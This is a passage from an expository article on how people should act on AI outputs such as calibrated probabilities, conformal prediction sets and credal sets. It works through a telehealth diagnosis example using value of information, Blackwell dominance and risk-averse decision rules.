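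A large sample weakens the first objection, because luck averages out over thousands of patients. The second objection applies however large the sample is, because an accuracy of 70% means little unless we know the highest accuracy that the evidence allows, which could be 71% or 99%.

### The ideal decision-maker

Hullman and colleagues instead calculate how well an ideal decision-maker would do with and without a signal, their term for whatever information she sees. She knows the utilities, the base rate of each state, and how often each signal occurs with each state. The calculation has four steps.

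1. For each possible signal, use Bayes' rule to find the probability of every state.
2. Find the action with the highest expected utility under those probabilities.
3. Average these expected utilities over all signals, weighting each by how often it occurs.
4. Subtract the expected utility of the best single action for someone who knows only the base rates.

In symbols, with signals v, states s, actions a and utility u:

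value of information = Σ_v p(v) × max_a Σ_s p(s | v) u(a, s) − max_a Σ_s p(s) u(a, s)

*The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) calls the first term the rational benchmark and the second the rational baseline. In its example, a person decides each evening whether to salt a car park. They lose 100 points for leaving it unsalted on a freezing night and 10 for salting it on a night that stays above freezing. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees with equal probability, so the chance of freezing is 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9% respectively.

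Someone who knows only the average chance, 8.0%, should never salt. Never salting loses an average of 8.0 points a night, compared with 9.2 for always salting. Someone who sees the standard deviation should salt when it is 4 or 5, which reduces the average loss to 5.7 points. The value of the information is therefore 2.3 points a night.

Wu and colleagues consider four displays for this forecast. One shows only the expected temperature, which is always 5°C, so this display is worth nothing. The others show a 95% interval, a shaded gradient and an animation of possible temperatures. All three reveal the standard deviation, so each is worth 2.3 points. The calculation measures only the information in a display, not how easy the display is to read.

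For some losses, the formula reduces to a familiar statistic, as Bickford Smith and colleagues' measure of uncertainty does. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows that the value of information is the average reduction in variance if the loss is squared error. For a yes-or-no outcome and a loss of −ln p, it is the mutual information between the signal and the outcome.

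### Three types of patient

Suppose the telehealth clinic sees three equally common types of patient, and the model gives the true probabilities for each type. The patient discussed so far is type 2. The prediction set again includes every condition with a probability of at least 0.30.

| Patient type | A | B | C | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | {A} |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | {A, B} |
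| 3 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | {A, B} |
| Base rate | 0.617 | 0.343 | 0.040 | |

In the first decision, the doctor must name the condition. A correct diagnosis is worth 1 and an error is worth 0. With no signal, she should always say A, which gives an expected utility of 0.617. With the probabilities, she should say A for types 1 and 2 and B for type 3, which gives (0.90 + 0.60 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.700. The difference, 0.083, is the value of the probabilities.

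Now suppose she sees only the set. If it is {A}, she says A and is right 90% of the time. If it is {A, B}, the patient is equally likely to be type 2 or type 3, so the probability of A is (0.60 + 0.35) / 2 = 0.475. The probability of B is also 0.475, so it makes no difference which she names. Her expected utility is (0.90 + 0.475 + 0.475) / 3 = 0.617, the same as with no signal. The set contains the true condition for 93% of patients, but its value to her is zero because she would do just as well by always saying A.

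The second decision adds the option of a referral, which is worth 0.70 whatever the patient's condition. With no signal, she should refer everyone, which gives 0.700. With the set, she should diagnose A when she sees {A} and refer when she sees {A, B}, which gives (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.767. The probabilities lead to the same actions, because the most likely condition for types 2 and 3 has a probability of only 0.60, so diagnosing it is worth less than referring. The set and the probabilities are therefore each worth 0.767 − 0.700 = 0.067.

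The set differs from the probabilities only in merging types 2 and 3. Merging them makes the set less valuable only when the two types need different actions, as they do when she has to name the condition. For the referral decision, the same action is best for both types, so the set loses no value. The table shows how the results change with the value of a referral.

| Worth of a referral | Expected utility, no signal | With the set | With the probabilities | Value of the set | Value of the probabilities |
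|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referral possible | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.700 | 0 | 0.083 |
| 0.55 | 0.617 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.050 | 0.083 |
| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| 0.95 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a referral is so good that no information could change the decision. The model, the sets and their coverage are the same in every row, but the set's value ranges from zero to as much as the probabilities' value.

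The value also depends on the mix of patients. In a clinic that saw only types 2 and 3, the set would always be {A, B}, so it would be worth nothing in any decision. The probabilities would be worth 0.125 for naming the condition but nothing if a referral were worth 0.70.

The second decision also shows that accuracy can be misleading, because the option with the higher expected utility produces fewer correct diagnoses. If the doctor refers types 2 and 3, the expected utility is 0.767, though only 30% of all patients get a correct diagnosis from her. If she uses the probabilities to diagnose everyone, 70% get a correct diagnosis, but the expected utility is 0.700.

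### When one signal is better for every decision

One source of information can be at least as useful as another for every decision. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied such comparisons using a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. An "experiment" is any source of signals whose probabilities depend on the state, such as whether a patient has A or B. A person who chooses by some rule has an expected loss in each state. One experiment is more informative than a second if, in every decision problem, any list of expected losses attainable with the second is also attainable with the first.

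Nobody can check every decision problem one by one, so Blackwell looked for a condition on the signals themselves. In modern terms, the second signal must be a garbling of the first. This means that someone who saw only the first signal could generate the second from it by a fixed rule. The rule may involve chance, but it must not use the true state. Börgers (2023), in *Notes on Blackwell Dominance*, writes the condition as

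P M = Q

Each row of P gives the probabilities of the first experiment's signals in one state, and Q does the same for the second experiment. Each row of M gives the probabilities that one of the first experiment's signals turns into each of the second experiment's signals. For the three types of patient, M always turns the first type's probabilities into {A} and the other two types' into {A, B}.

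Garbling can't help an ideal decision-maker, because if she has the probabilities, she can work out the set herself and do whatever she would have done with the set alone.

Börgers also gives an equivalent condition in terms of beliefs, which is that the more informative signal spreads them out around the same average. After seeing {A, B}, for example, the ideal doctor's probabilities are 0.475, 0.475 and 0.05, the average of those for types 2 and 3. For any fixed action, her expected utility changes along a straight line as her beliefs change. Her best available expected utility is the highest of these lines at each point, so it curves upwards or stays straight, and spreading out her beliefs can't lower its average.

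The converse, which is harder to prove, states that if the second signal is not a garbling of the first, the second does better in at least one decision. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for problems with two states and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with the proof for experiments with finitely many outcomes and extended it to experiments with infinitely many outcomes.

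For an ideal risk-neutral user, then, a set, range, single best answer or refusal computed from a predictive distribution can never be worth more than the distribution itself. This includes conformal sets, once developers have fixed the threshold. The coverage guarantee adds nothing for this user, because she already knows how often each condition occurs with each set. Real people rarely know this, so they need other decision rules.

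A risk-averse user may not need the whole distribution. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves that suitably designed prediction sets contain all the information such a user needs to maximise the utility they can be assured of with high probability.

### Signals that have no overall ranking

Each of two signals may be better than the other for some decisions, even if both come from the same model. Suppose the clinic raises the cut-off for including a condition from 0.30 to 0.40. The three types of patient now get the sets {A}, {A} and {B}.

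| Cut-off | Coverage | Value for naming the condition | Value with a referral worth 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 93% | 0 | 0.067 |
| 0.40 | 70% | 0.083 | 0.033 |

The smaller sets are as good as the probabilities for naming the condition, but they are worth only half as much as the larger sets when the doctor can refer the patient. Neither kind of set is a garbling of the other, because one merges types 2 and 3 and the other merges types 1 and 2.

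Two systems can make different predictions and still have the same Brier score. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) compares two perfectly calibrated systems for detecting cancerous blood cells, where half of the cells are cancerous. System A gives a probability of cancer of 0 for one-sixth of the cells, 1 for another sixth, and 0.5 for the rest. System B gives about 0.21 for half of the cells and 0.79 for the other half. Both systems' predictions have the same variance around the base rate, so their Brier scores are identical.

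In this example, treating a patient is worth 1 − t if the cell is cancerous and −t if it is not, and doing nothing is worth 0. A person should therefore treat when the probability of cancer is above t. A low threshold suits a disease that is dangerous to miss and has a mild treatment.

| Treatment threshold t | Expected utility, no signal | With system A | With system B | Value of A | Value of B |
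|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.292 | 0.269 | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.144 | 0.083 | 0.144 |

At a threshold of 0.25, a person with no signal treats everyone, so the gain comes from finding patients who can safely go untreated. System A identifies some of them with certainty. System B's lower prediction, 0.21, is just below the threshold, so acting on it gains little. At a threshold of 0.50, system A's many predictions of 0.5 don't help the person decide whether to treat, while every prediction from system B shows which action is better.

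*Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (Feng, Qian and Tang, 2025) defines the "informativeness gap" of one predictor over another as its largest advantage in expected payoff in any decision about a yes-or-no outcome. To make payoffs comparable, the paper considers only decisions in which each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes. By its formula, A's largest advantage over B is 0.07, and B's largest advantage over A is 0.12. On the same scale, a perfect predictor has an advantage of 0.5 over one that always gives a probability of 50%. A developer serving many unknown users might therefore choose B, since its worst shortfall is smaller, but a doctor who knows that her threshold is 0.25 should still choose A.

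Blackwell found a similar gap in the ranking when he studied a sampling problem. A statistician knows how common each of two traits is and wants to find out whether they occur independently or together at some other known rate. For each observation, she can examine a random person from one of four groups: people with the first trait, people without it, people with the second trait, or people without it. For every decision that depends on the answer, sampling from the rarest group is the most informative option and sampling from the most common group is the least. Except in special cases, the other two groups have no ranking that holds for every decision.

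Rankings are more easily lost when there are more than two states. Blackwell gives an example with three states in which, after an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities, two experiments can no longer be ranked. A doctor whose patient could have any of three conditions therefore shouldn't expect one of two separately trained models to be better for every decision.

### Limits of the measure

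The value of information is the most that anyone could gain on average from a signal. As Amin and colleagues point out, it is never negative, because an ideal user can ignore a signal that doesn't help. Real people can end up worse off, for instance because they count the same evidence twice. A doctor may do this if a model's recommendation already reflects a test result she has seen. Suppose the base rate is 50% and the test raises the probability of disease to 75%. If the model's output is 75% because of that test and the doctor treats it as independent evidence, she arrives at 90%.

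*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares how information could be used with how people actually use it when detecting faked videos. It estimates how much an ideal agent could gain from everything available, which includes people's own judgements, the AI's predictions and seven features of the videos. The AI's predictions alone would give that agent about 65% of the possible gain. People's unaided judgements would give about 15%, and the judgements they made with the AI's help about 30%. People's decisions did not reflect most of the useful information in the AI's predictions.

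An ideal user also corrects for miscalibration. If 60% of patients with a score of 80% have the condition, she treats that score as a 60% probability. Temperature scaling is therefore worth nothing to her, because it changes the scores without changing which patients she can tell apart. It can be worth a lot to a doctor who takes the scores literally.

The calculation also requires someone to state the utilities. Hullman and colleagues note that methods for fitting prediction sets to a decision usually take the losses as given, and they call for better ways to elicit them from experts. A doctor may find it hard to say whether a referral is worth 0.55 or 0.70, but the set has 60% of the value of the probabilities at 0.55 and all of it at 0.70. When utilities are unclear, Guo and colleagues propose checking whether one signal beats another across a whole family of payoff functions. This avoids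 choosing a single function, but it may be that neither signal is better under all of them. Jessica Hullman similarly argues in the blog post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* that nobody can judge whether sets are good enough for decision-making without considering the particular decision and how people would make it without them.

The probabilities in the formula also have to come from data. Guo and colleagues train a model to predict the outcome from the signal, find the best action under its predictions, and average the resulting payoffs. They recommend testing on cases not used for training, since otherwise the signal may look more valuable than it is. Sets can be especially difficult because many may be too rare for reliable estimates. For example, seven skin conditions give 128 possible sets.

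Finally, the result depends on what the person already knows. Suppose the telehealth doctor could recognise each patient's type from the photograph and knew how often each type had each condition. Her expected utility for naming the condition would already be 0.700 before she saw any output, so neither the probabilities nor the set would be worth anything to her. Hullman and colleagues conclude that prediction sets make sense as a decision aid only for people who do not fully know how features relate to outcomes. Assuming instead that she knows only the base rates is hardly more realistic, because a clinic would have little reason to leave the decision to a doctor who could learn nothing from the photograph.

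## What is the best use of a probability, a set or a range of probabilities?

Unlike the ideal decision-maker, the telehealth doctor usually knows only what is on her screen and its guarantee, so she needs a rule for choosing an action from that information. Simeone shows that the right rule depends on what she wants and how much she knows about the true probabilities. A risk-neutral person wants the highest average utility, while a risk-averse person wants a utility she can count on with high probability, even if the average is lower.

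Most of the examples here use the same choice between a cream and a referral. The cream is worth 100, or 0 if the patient has B, and the referral is worth 80, or 90 if the patient has B. If p is the probability of B, the expected utility is 100(1 − p) for the cream and 80 + 10p for the referral, so the cream is better on average when p is below about 18%.

### Trusting calibrated probabilities

If the probabilities are calibrated, a risk-neutral doctor should act as if they were true. Calibration means that, among patients given exactly the same three probabilities, the conditions occur with those frequencies. The expected utility of an action is therefore the average utility that this group would get from it, so the action with the highest expected utility is the best one for the group. No rule that uses only the prediction can do better, because it can't distinguish between patients in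 the same group.

The result compares only rules of that kind. If a calibrated but uninformative model gives every patient the base rates, acting on them is still optimal in this sense, even though every patient gets the same action.

Calibrating the whole list of probabilities is also hard. Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2025) note in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* that the data needed to calibrate a model without making it less accurate grows exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. The usual calibration error covers only the top label, so it is little help to a doctor whose decision depends on whether the probability of B, often the second-ranked label, is above 18%.

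They therefore study a weaker property called decision calibration. Patients are grouped by the action recommended based on the predictions, and the average prediction in each group has to match the actual frequencies. The doctor has two actions, so her model has to pass only two checks.

Suppose the model recommends the cream for a group of patients, giving half of them a 5% probability of B and the other half 15%. The group passes the check if 10% of all its patients have B. Giving everyone the cream then has an average utility of 90, regardless of which patients have B. The individual predictions could still be badly wrong. If B occurred in 20% of the first half and in nobody in the second, referring the first half would raise the average to 91. But if the predictions are right, the same change would lower it to about 83. The group passes the check in both cases, so a doctor who relies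 on it has more to lose than to gain from overriding the predictions.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Following a decision-calibrated model gives the same average utility in every population that passes the checks. In one of those populations every prediction is right, and no other rule does better there. So no rule based on the predictions can have a better worst case, which makes following the model minimax optimal. This guarantee is weaker than the one for full calibration, because another rule may still do better in the population the doctor actually faces.

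With other partial guarantees, the best rule may be to adjust the predictions before acting on them. Some recalibration methods make predictions right only on average within a range. Suppose predictions for B between 10% and 30% average 20%, and 20% of those patients have B. The minimax rule then treats everyone in the range as having a 20% probability. A patient with a prediction of 15% therefore gets a referral, although acting on the 15% itself would favour the cream.

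Caution of this kind seems to reduce utility only slightly. Kiyani and colleagues used bicycle-hire data to test a minimax rule for deciding how much capacity to provide. On ordinary test data, the minimax rule gave an average utility of 0.463, compared with 0.474 for a rule that treated the predictions as correct. They then changed the outcomes to lower the utility of the latter rule as much as the model's partial guarantee allowed. Its utility fell to 0.393, and that of the minimax rule fell to 0.412. A test on house prices showed the same pattern.

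Two calibrated models can also disagree. If one gives a 10% probability of B and the other gives 30%, each may be right on average over all patients who get that number from it, but calibration doesn't guarantee that either is right for the patients who get both numbers. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) proposes judging each decision rule by its value under the worst probabilities consistent with every model's calibration.

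### The best worst case in a set

Risk-averse people need a different measure. An action's value-at-risk at level α is the highest utility it reaches with a probability of at least 1 − α. Suppose a patient has disease A, B or C with probabilities of 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05. The cream has a utility of 100 if the disease is A or C, which has a probability of 91%, and 0 if it is B. Its value-at-risk is 100 at the 10% level but 0 at the 5% level, while the referral's value-at-risk is 80 at both levels. A doctor who accepts a 10% risk of falling short should therefore prescribe the cream, and one who accepts only 5% should refer the patient.

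*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* considers a risk-averse person who has only a prediction set and its marginal coverage guarantee. It proves that she should use the max-min rule, which is to choose the action whose lowest utility over the labels in the set is highest. For {A, B}, the lowest utility is 0 for the cream and 80 for the referral, so she should refer.

The rule gives her a guaranteed utility, here 80, which is the action's lowest utility over the conditions in the set. She gets at least this utility whenever the set contains the true condition. If the set contains the true condition for at least 90% of patients, she gets at least the guaranteed utility for at least 90% of them.

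No rule has a better worst case than max-min. Suppose a doctor prescribes the cream whenever she sees {A, B}. Her patients could all get this set and all have B. Coverage would then be 100%, so the guarantee would hold, but the cream would be worth nothing to any of them. A similar population exists for every rule and every set. This result applies to error rates below 50%. Other rules may do equally well, because the worst case depends on the least favourable set, and a doctor could depart from max-min on easier sets without necessarily making her worst case worse.

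Andrews and Chen (2025), in *Certified Decisions*, reach a similar conclusion about confidence sets in economics. They start from any method that recommends an action together with a limit on its loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α. For each recommendation, the states in which the limit would hold form a confidence set, because they include the true state whenever the limit holds. Choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over that set gives a limit at least as tight as the original. People who want such limits therefore lose nothing by considering only worst-case choices over sets.

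The same idea explains why a risk-averse person can do without the full probabilities, provided that the set suits her decision. For the patient with probabilities of 0.86, 0.09 and 0.05, adding labels in order of probability until they reach 90% gives {A, B}. With this set, the max-min choice is a referral, which guarantees 80. But {A, C} also has enough coverage, at 91%, and with it the choice becomes the cream, which guarantees 100. The better set for this decision leaves out B, the one dangerous condition, although B is nearly twice as likely as C, so a doctor who read the set as a list of the likeliest diagnoses would be badly misled.

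*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* tests sets designed in this way on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four actions. Acting on calibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility, as the theory predicts, but it meant doing nothing for over 60% of the patients with COVID-19. The risk-averse method, with an error rate of 2%, cut this to below 10% and lowered average utility by less than 5%. In the utility table, doing nothing about COVID-19 scored 0 and quarantine, the best response, scored 10. A hospital that finds the 60% unacceptable may be risk-averse, or its utility table may understate the harm of a missed case.

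### Failures that the guarantee allows

A marginal guarantee can hold even if one of the actions is dangerous. Suppose a clinic refers 900 patients and achieves the guaranteed utility for all of them. It prescribes the cream to another 100 and achieves the guaranteed utility for only 50. The clinic then achieves the guaranteed utility for 95% of patients overall, but for only half of those who get the cream.

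Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, construct sets whose coverage holds separately for each action. This is harder than guaranteeing coverage for groups fixed in advance, because a patient's group depends on the action chosen, which depends on the set. These sets always lead to a decision rule that is safe for each action, but the best rule with that safety guarantee may not come from any of them.

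On the same chest X-rays, with a target error rate of 5%, only their method achieved the required coverage for every action. It also led to fewer harmful decisions. Its sets averaged 3.37 labels, slightly more than the 3.25 of the earlier risk-averse method, but there were only four possible labels, so both methods usually listed most or all of them. The guarantee is also an average over everyone who gets the same action, so it does not hold for each individual patient.

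Value-at-risk also does not measure how bad the failures are. Suppose the cream is so harmful to patients with B that its utility for them is −1,000 instead of 0. For the patient with a 9% probability of B, the cream's value-at-risk at the 10% level is still 100, so a doctor who maximises value-at-risk would still prescribe it. The cream's expected utility has fallen from 91 to 1, so a risk-neutral doctor would refer the patient, taking less risk than the supposedly risk-averse doctor.

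Simeone discusses conditional value-at-risk, which takes severity into account by averaging utility over the worst share α of outcomes. For the cream, the worst 10% of outcomes are the 9% with B and another 1% with a utility of 100, so the average is −890. For the referral, it is 80. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Control* (2026) extends conformal methods to a family of measures that includes conditional value-at-risk. Its method uses held-out cases to calculate an upper bound on a decision rule's risk that holds with a chosen probability.

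Another approach is to minimise expected loss, while assuming the worst about any probabilities that the set does not specify. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, derive a formula for the largest expected loss that an action can have:

largest expected loss = L_in + α × max(0, L_out − L_in)

Here L_in is the action's greatest loss over the labels in the set, and L_out is its greatest loss over the other labels. The labels outside the set have a total probability of at most α. In the worst case, the label with loss L_out has probability α and the label with loss L_in has probability 1 − α.

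Suppose the doctor sees {A, C} with 90% coverage, and define loss as 100 minus utility. The cream has a loss of 0 inside the set and 100 outside, so its largest expected loss is 10. The referral has a loss of 20 inside and 10 outside, so its largest expected loss is 20, and she should prescribe the cream. If the cream's utility for B were −1,000, its loss outside the set would be 1,100 and its largest expected loss would be 110, so she should refer the patient. Under the max-min rule she would prescribe the cream in both cases, because that rule uses only the utilities inside the set.

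The derivation assumes that coverage holds for each patient, which conformal prediction can't ensure. Wang and Dobriban apply the rule to sets with marginal coverage anyway and rely on experiments to show that it helps. In their test on the chest X-rays, applying the rule to ordinary conformal sets made little difference under the original losses. When they raised the losses for severe mistakes about tenfold, the earlier risk-averse method's average loss rose sharply at higher error rates. Wang and Dobriban's method kept a stable average loss and almost eliminated the most serious mistakes.

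A safe alternative also limits the average loss from failed guarantees. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, a referral is always worth 0.60, and the doctor follows the program's recommendation only if it guarantees at least 0.60. If the guarantee fails at most 5% of the time, a bound from Andrews and Chen implies that her average utility is at least 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. She therefore loses at most 0.03 on average compared with referring everyone.

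All these results assume that the action doesn't affect what the model predicts. That is reasonable for a diagnosis but not for recovery time, which depends on the treatment. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) therefore considers a separate set of outcomes for each action and extends the max-min rule to choose the action whose set has the best worst case. A guarantee of 90% coverage for each action separately may not be enough to justify this rule, because it can favour actions whose sets are too optimistic.

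### Ranges and averages of probabilities

A decision-maker who applies the cautious rule to a credal set calculates each action's lowest expected utility over the distributions in the set and chooses the action whose lowest expected utility is highest.

Suppose that, of 100 past patients with the same observations as the new patient, 9 had B. Treating 9% as the probability of B gives an expected utility of 91 for the cream and 80.9 for the referral. But the estimate of 91 comes from a limited sample. Simeone shows that, for any fixed action, the true expected utility is below such an estimate about half the time, even in large samples.

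One way to build a credal set is to include every distribution within a distance r of the observed frequencies. With n past patients and k possible conditions, Simeone gives

r = √((k ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any group of conditions. The set then contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − δ. For three conditions and δ = 0.05, r is 0.16 with 100 patients and 0.05 with 1,000.

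| Past patients | With B | Range for B | Lowest expected utility, cream | Lowest expected utility, referral | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 0% to 25% | 75 | 80 | Referral |
| 1,000 | 90 | 4% to 14% | 86 | 80 | Cream |

If the credal set contains the true distribution, the true expected utility can't be below the lowest expected utility across the set. That minimum is therefore too high in at most 5% of repeated samples. This guarantee applies to the average over similar patients, whereas the one from the max-min rule for a prediction set applies to individual outcomes.

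If 9% of such patients really have B, a designer who insists on 95% coverage for them has to include B in the set, because A and C together make up only 91%. The max-min rule then selects a referral no matter how much data there is. But the credal set shrinks as data accumulates, and with 1,000 past patients its rule already selects the cream.

Under the cautious rule for credal sets, choosing at random can improve the worst case. With 100 past patients, always referring guarantees 80. Giving the cream to one patient in eleven, chosen at random, and referring the others guarantees about 82, because the two actions do worst at opposite ends of the range. Simeone notes that such randomisation conflicts with wanting a system to treat identical cases alike, and few clinics would accept it.

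A risk-neutral person using Bayesian methods should maximise expected utility under the posterior predictive distribution, which is the weighted average of the models' predictions. Averaging an action's expected utility over the models gives the same answer as calculating it once from the averaged probabilities.

Suppose that five equally plausible models put the probability of B at 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.40. A Bayesian doctor gives each model a weight of one-fifth and uses the average, 0.15. At that probability the cream is worth 85 and the referral 81.5, so she prescribes the cream. A doctor who treats the five models as a credal set compares the lowest value of each option, which is 60 for the cream and 80.5 for the referral, so she refers the patient. The Bayesian doctor does better on average if the prior and the models are right. The credal doctor does not need to say how plausible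 each model is, but one extreme model can determine her choice, as the model that gives 0.40 does here.

### Several strategies for one set

A risk-neutral person who gets an ordinary prediction set has no rule comparable to "act as if the probabilities were true". Hullman and colleagues formalise several strategies that people might use instead, and one example shows how they differ.

Suppose the doctor's initial probabilities are the clinic's base rates of 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C. The program then shows her the set {B, C}, with 95% coverage. A correct diagnosis is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and a referral is worth 0.60. Without the set, she would refer the patient, because her most likely diagnosis has a probability of only 0.50.

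She might use the set to check her own answer. She had A in mind and sees that it is missing from the set, so she gives A the remaining 5%. She divides the 95% between B and C in proportion to her earlier beliefs, which were two to one in favour of B. This gives B a probability of 0.95 × 2/3 = 0.633, which is above 0.60, so she diagnoses B.

This update treats the 95% as the probability that this particular set is right, which marginal coverage does not justify. Hullman and colleagues add that the update implies a false belief that the sets the program can generate never overlap. The coverage level also matters a lot to her choice, because at any level below 90% the same reasoning would give B less than 0.60 and she would refer.

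She could also treat every label in the set as equally likely and ignore everything outside it. B and C then get 0.50 each, so she refers. Neither her earlier beliefs nor the coverage level affects this choice. If she could not refer, she would choose between B and C at random.

Another strategy is to extend the set to include similar labels. If A looks much like B, she may consider A plausible even though the program left it out. Here the extended set contains all three conditions and rules none out, so she keeps her original beliefs and refers. With hundreds of possible labels, the extended set could still rule out most of them.

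A busy doctor may use the set to save attention. Hullman and colleagues describe this with a model called rational inattention, which measures the effort of thinking by how much it reduces the entropy of a person's beliefs. Telling all three conditions apart would remove 1.46 bits of uncertainty. If the effort of removing each bit lowers her utility by 0.30, a full examination would leave her with 1 − 0.44 = 0.56, less than a referral. If she considers only B and C, the examination removes 0.92 bits and the effort lowers her utility by 0.28. She expects to be right 95% of the time, so her expected utility is 0.95 − 0.28 = 0.67, and the examination is now worth doing.

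Finally, she might use the max-min rule. Either diagnosis in the set could be wrong and therefore worth nothing, so she refers. She would refer even if a referral were worth only 0.01. If she could not refer, every diagnosis would have a worst case of 0, and the rule would give her no way to choose between them.

The best strategy depends on how often each condition occurs among patients who get this set, and the set does not include that information. Suppose three clinics have the same base rates and at least 95% coverage. In the first, 70% of the patients who get {B, C} have B, 25% have C and 5% have A. In the second, the shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. In the third, only one patient in twenty gets {B, C}. All of those patients have A, and every other patient gets a set that contains their true condition. The table gives the doctor's average utility for patients who get {B, C}.

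| Strategy | What she does | First clinic | Second clinic | Third clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking her own answer | Diagnoses B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Splitting belief evenly | Refers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Extending to similar labels | Refers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Saving attention | Examines the patient for B and C only | 0.67 | 0.67 | −0.28 |
| Best worst case | Refers | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

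In the second clinic, the doctor who checks her own answer does worse than if she had ignored the set. In the third, the best action is to diagnose A, the one condition the set excludes. Any rule that uses only the set, its coverage level and the base rates gives the same recommendation in all three clinics, so it can't be best in all of them. The developers could solve this by showing how often each condition occurred in past cases where the set was {B, C}, but the doctor would then be deciding from probabilities again.

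## What if the person knows something the model does not?

The doctor may have private information, which is knowledge relevant to the decision that the model lacks. *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a patient's demeanour, mood and smell, which are hard to turn into data. The rules for using probabilities, sets and ranges assumed that the doctor has little to go on except the model's output. When she has private information, even a perfectly calibrated probability can be the wrong number to act on.

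### A sign that only the doctor sees

Suppose a model gives every patient a 70% probability of having a disease, and 70% of them have it, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Half of the patients have a sign that the doctor notices when she talks to them but that isn't in the model's data. The disease affects 95% of patients with the sign and 45% of those without it.

Treating a healthy patient carries a loss of 0.6 and leaving a sick one untreated carries a loss of 0.4, so treatment is worthwhile when the probability of disease is above 60%. A doctor who relies only on the model's prediction therefore treats everyone.

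| Policy | Cost per patient with the sign | Cost per patient without it | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 | 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Treat only patients with the sign | 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03 | 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18 | 0.105 |

The 70% is correct as an average over patients with the same model inputs, but it is wrong for both of the groups that the doctor can tell apart. Hullman and colleagues point out that trusting the model is most harmful when its inputs are uninformative and the private information reveals the answer. If every sick patient had the sign and no healthy patient did, a doctor who used the sign would make no errors, while one who trusted the model would still lose 0.18 per patient.

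The doctor can combine the sign with the model's probability if she knows how informative the sign is. In this example, 68% of sick patients have it and 8% of healthy ones do, a ratio of about 8 to 1. Multiplying the model's odds of 7 to 3 by this ratio gives odds of 19 to 1, or a probability of 95%. The ratio has to come from patients to whom the model gives the same probability. Otherwise, she may count the same evidence twice.

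Averaging her estimate with the model's is simpler, but it doesn't work. If she knows the rates are 95% and 45%, averaging each with the model's 70% gives 82.5% and 57.5%, both less accurate than her own figures. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* notes that combining calibrated forecasts is hard when nobody knows how their information overlaps.

In an extreme case, the doctor's and the model's estimates may reflect none of what they jointly know. Collina and colleagues give an example with two random bits, which could stand for two unrelated traits that each occur in half of all patients. Suppose patients have a disease exactly when they have one trait but not both. If the model knows only about one trait and the doctor only about the other, each will estimate a 50% probability of disease. They would agree completely, even though together they have enough information to be certain.

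### Sets, posteriors and refusals

Coverage guarantees have the same limitation. If the program shows {disease} for every patient with the 70% prediction, coverage is 70% overall, but 95% for patients with the sign and 45% for those without it.

A higher target does not solve the problem. At 90%, the program has to return {disease, healthy} for everyone. The worst-case loss is then 0.6 for treating and 0.4 for not treating, so under the max-min rule the doctor treats nobody, at an average loss of 0.28. If someone recorded the sign, which separate calibration requires, developers could calibrate separately for patients with and without it. The program would then return {disease} for patients with the sign and both labels for the rest, and the same rule would lead the doctor to treat only patients with the sign, at an average loss of 0.105.

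A Bayesian posterior becomes more misleading as data accumulates. With enough past patients, every plausible model gives a probability close to 70%, so the epistemic part of the uncertainty almost disappears. A credal set built from 1,000 patients with Simeone's formula would run from about 65% to 75%, which excludes both 95% and 45%. Under the entropy split, the remaining 0.88 bits would count as aleatoric, although checking for the sign removes 0.24 of them on average. Agreement among the models is therefore no reason for the doctor to ignore what she has seen.

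Selective prediction doesn't help either. The model assigns all patients the same uncertainty, so no threshold would refer only the patients for whom the doctor's observation matters.

### Calibrating to the doctor's own judgement

One remedy is to ask the doctor for her estimate before she sees the model's and use it as an extra input. Hullman and colleagues suggest a predictor that is multicalibrated with respect to both the person's predictions and the model's. Among patients with the same doctor's estimate, model's estimate and final probability, the disease would occur at a rate equal to that final probability. In the example, the doctor's estimates differ between patients with and without the sign, so the screen would show 95% or 45%.

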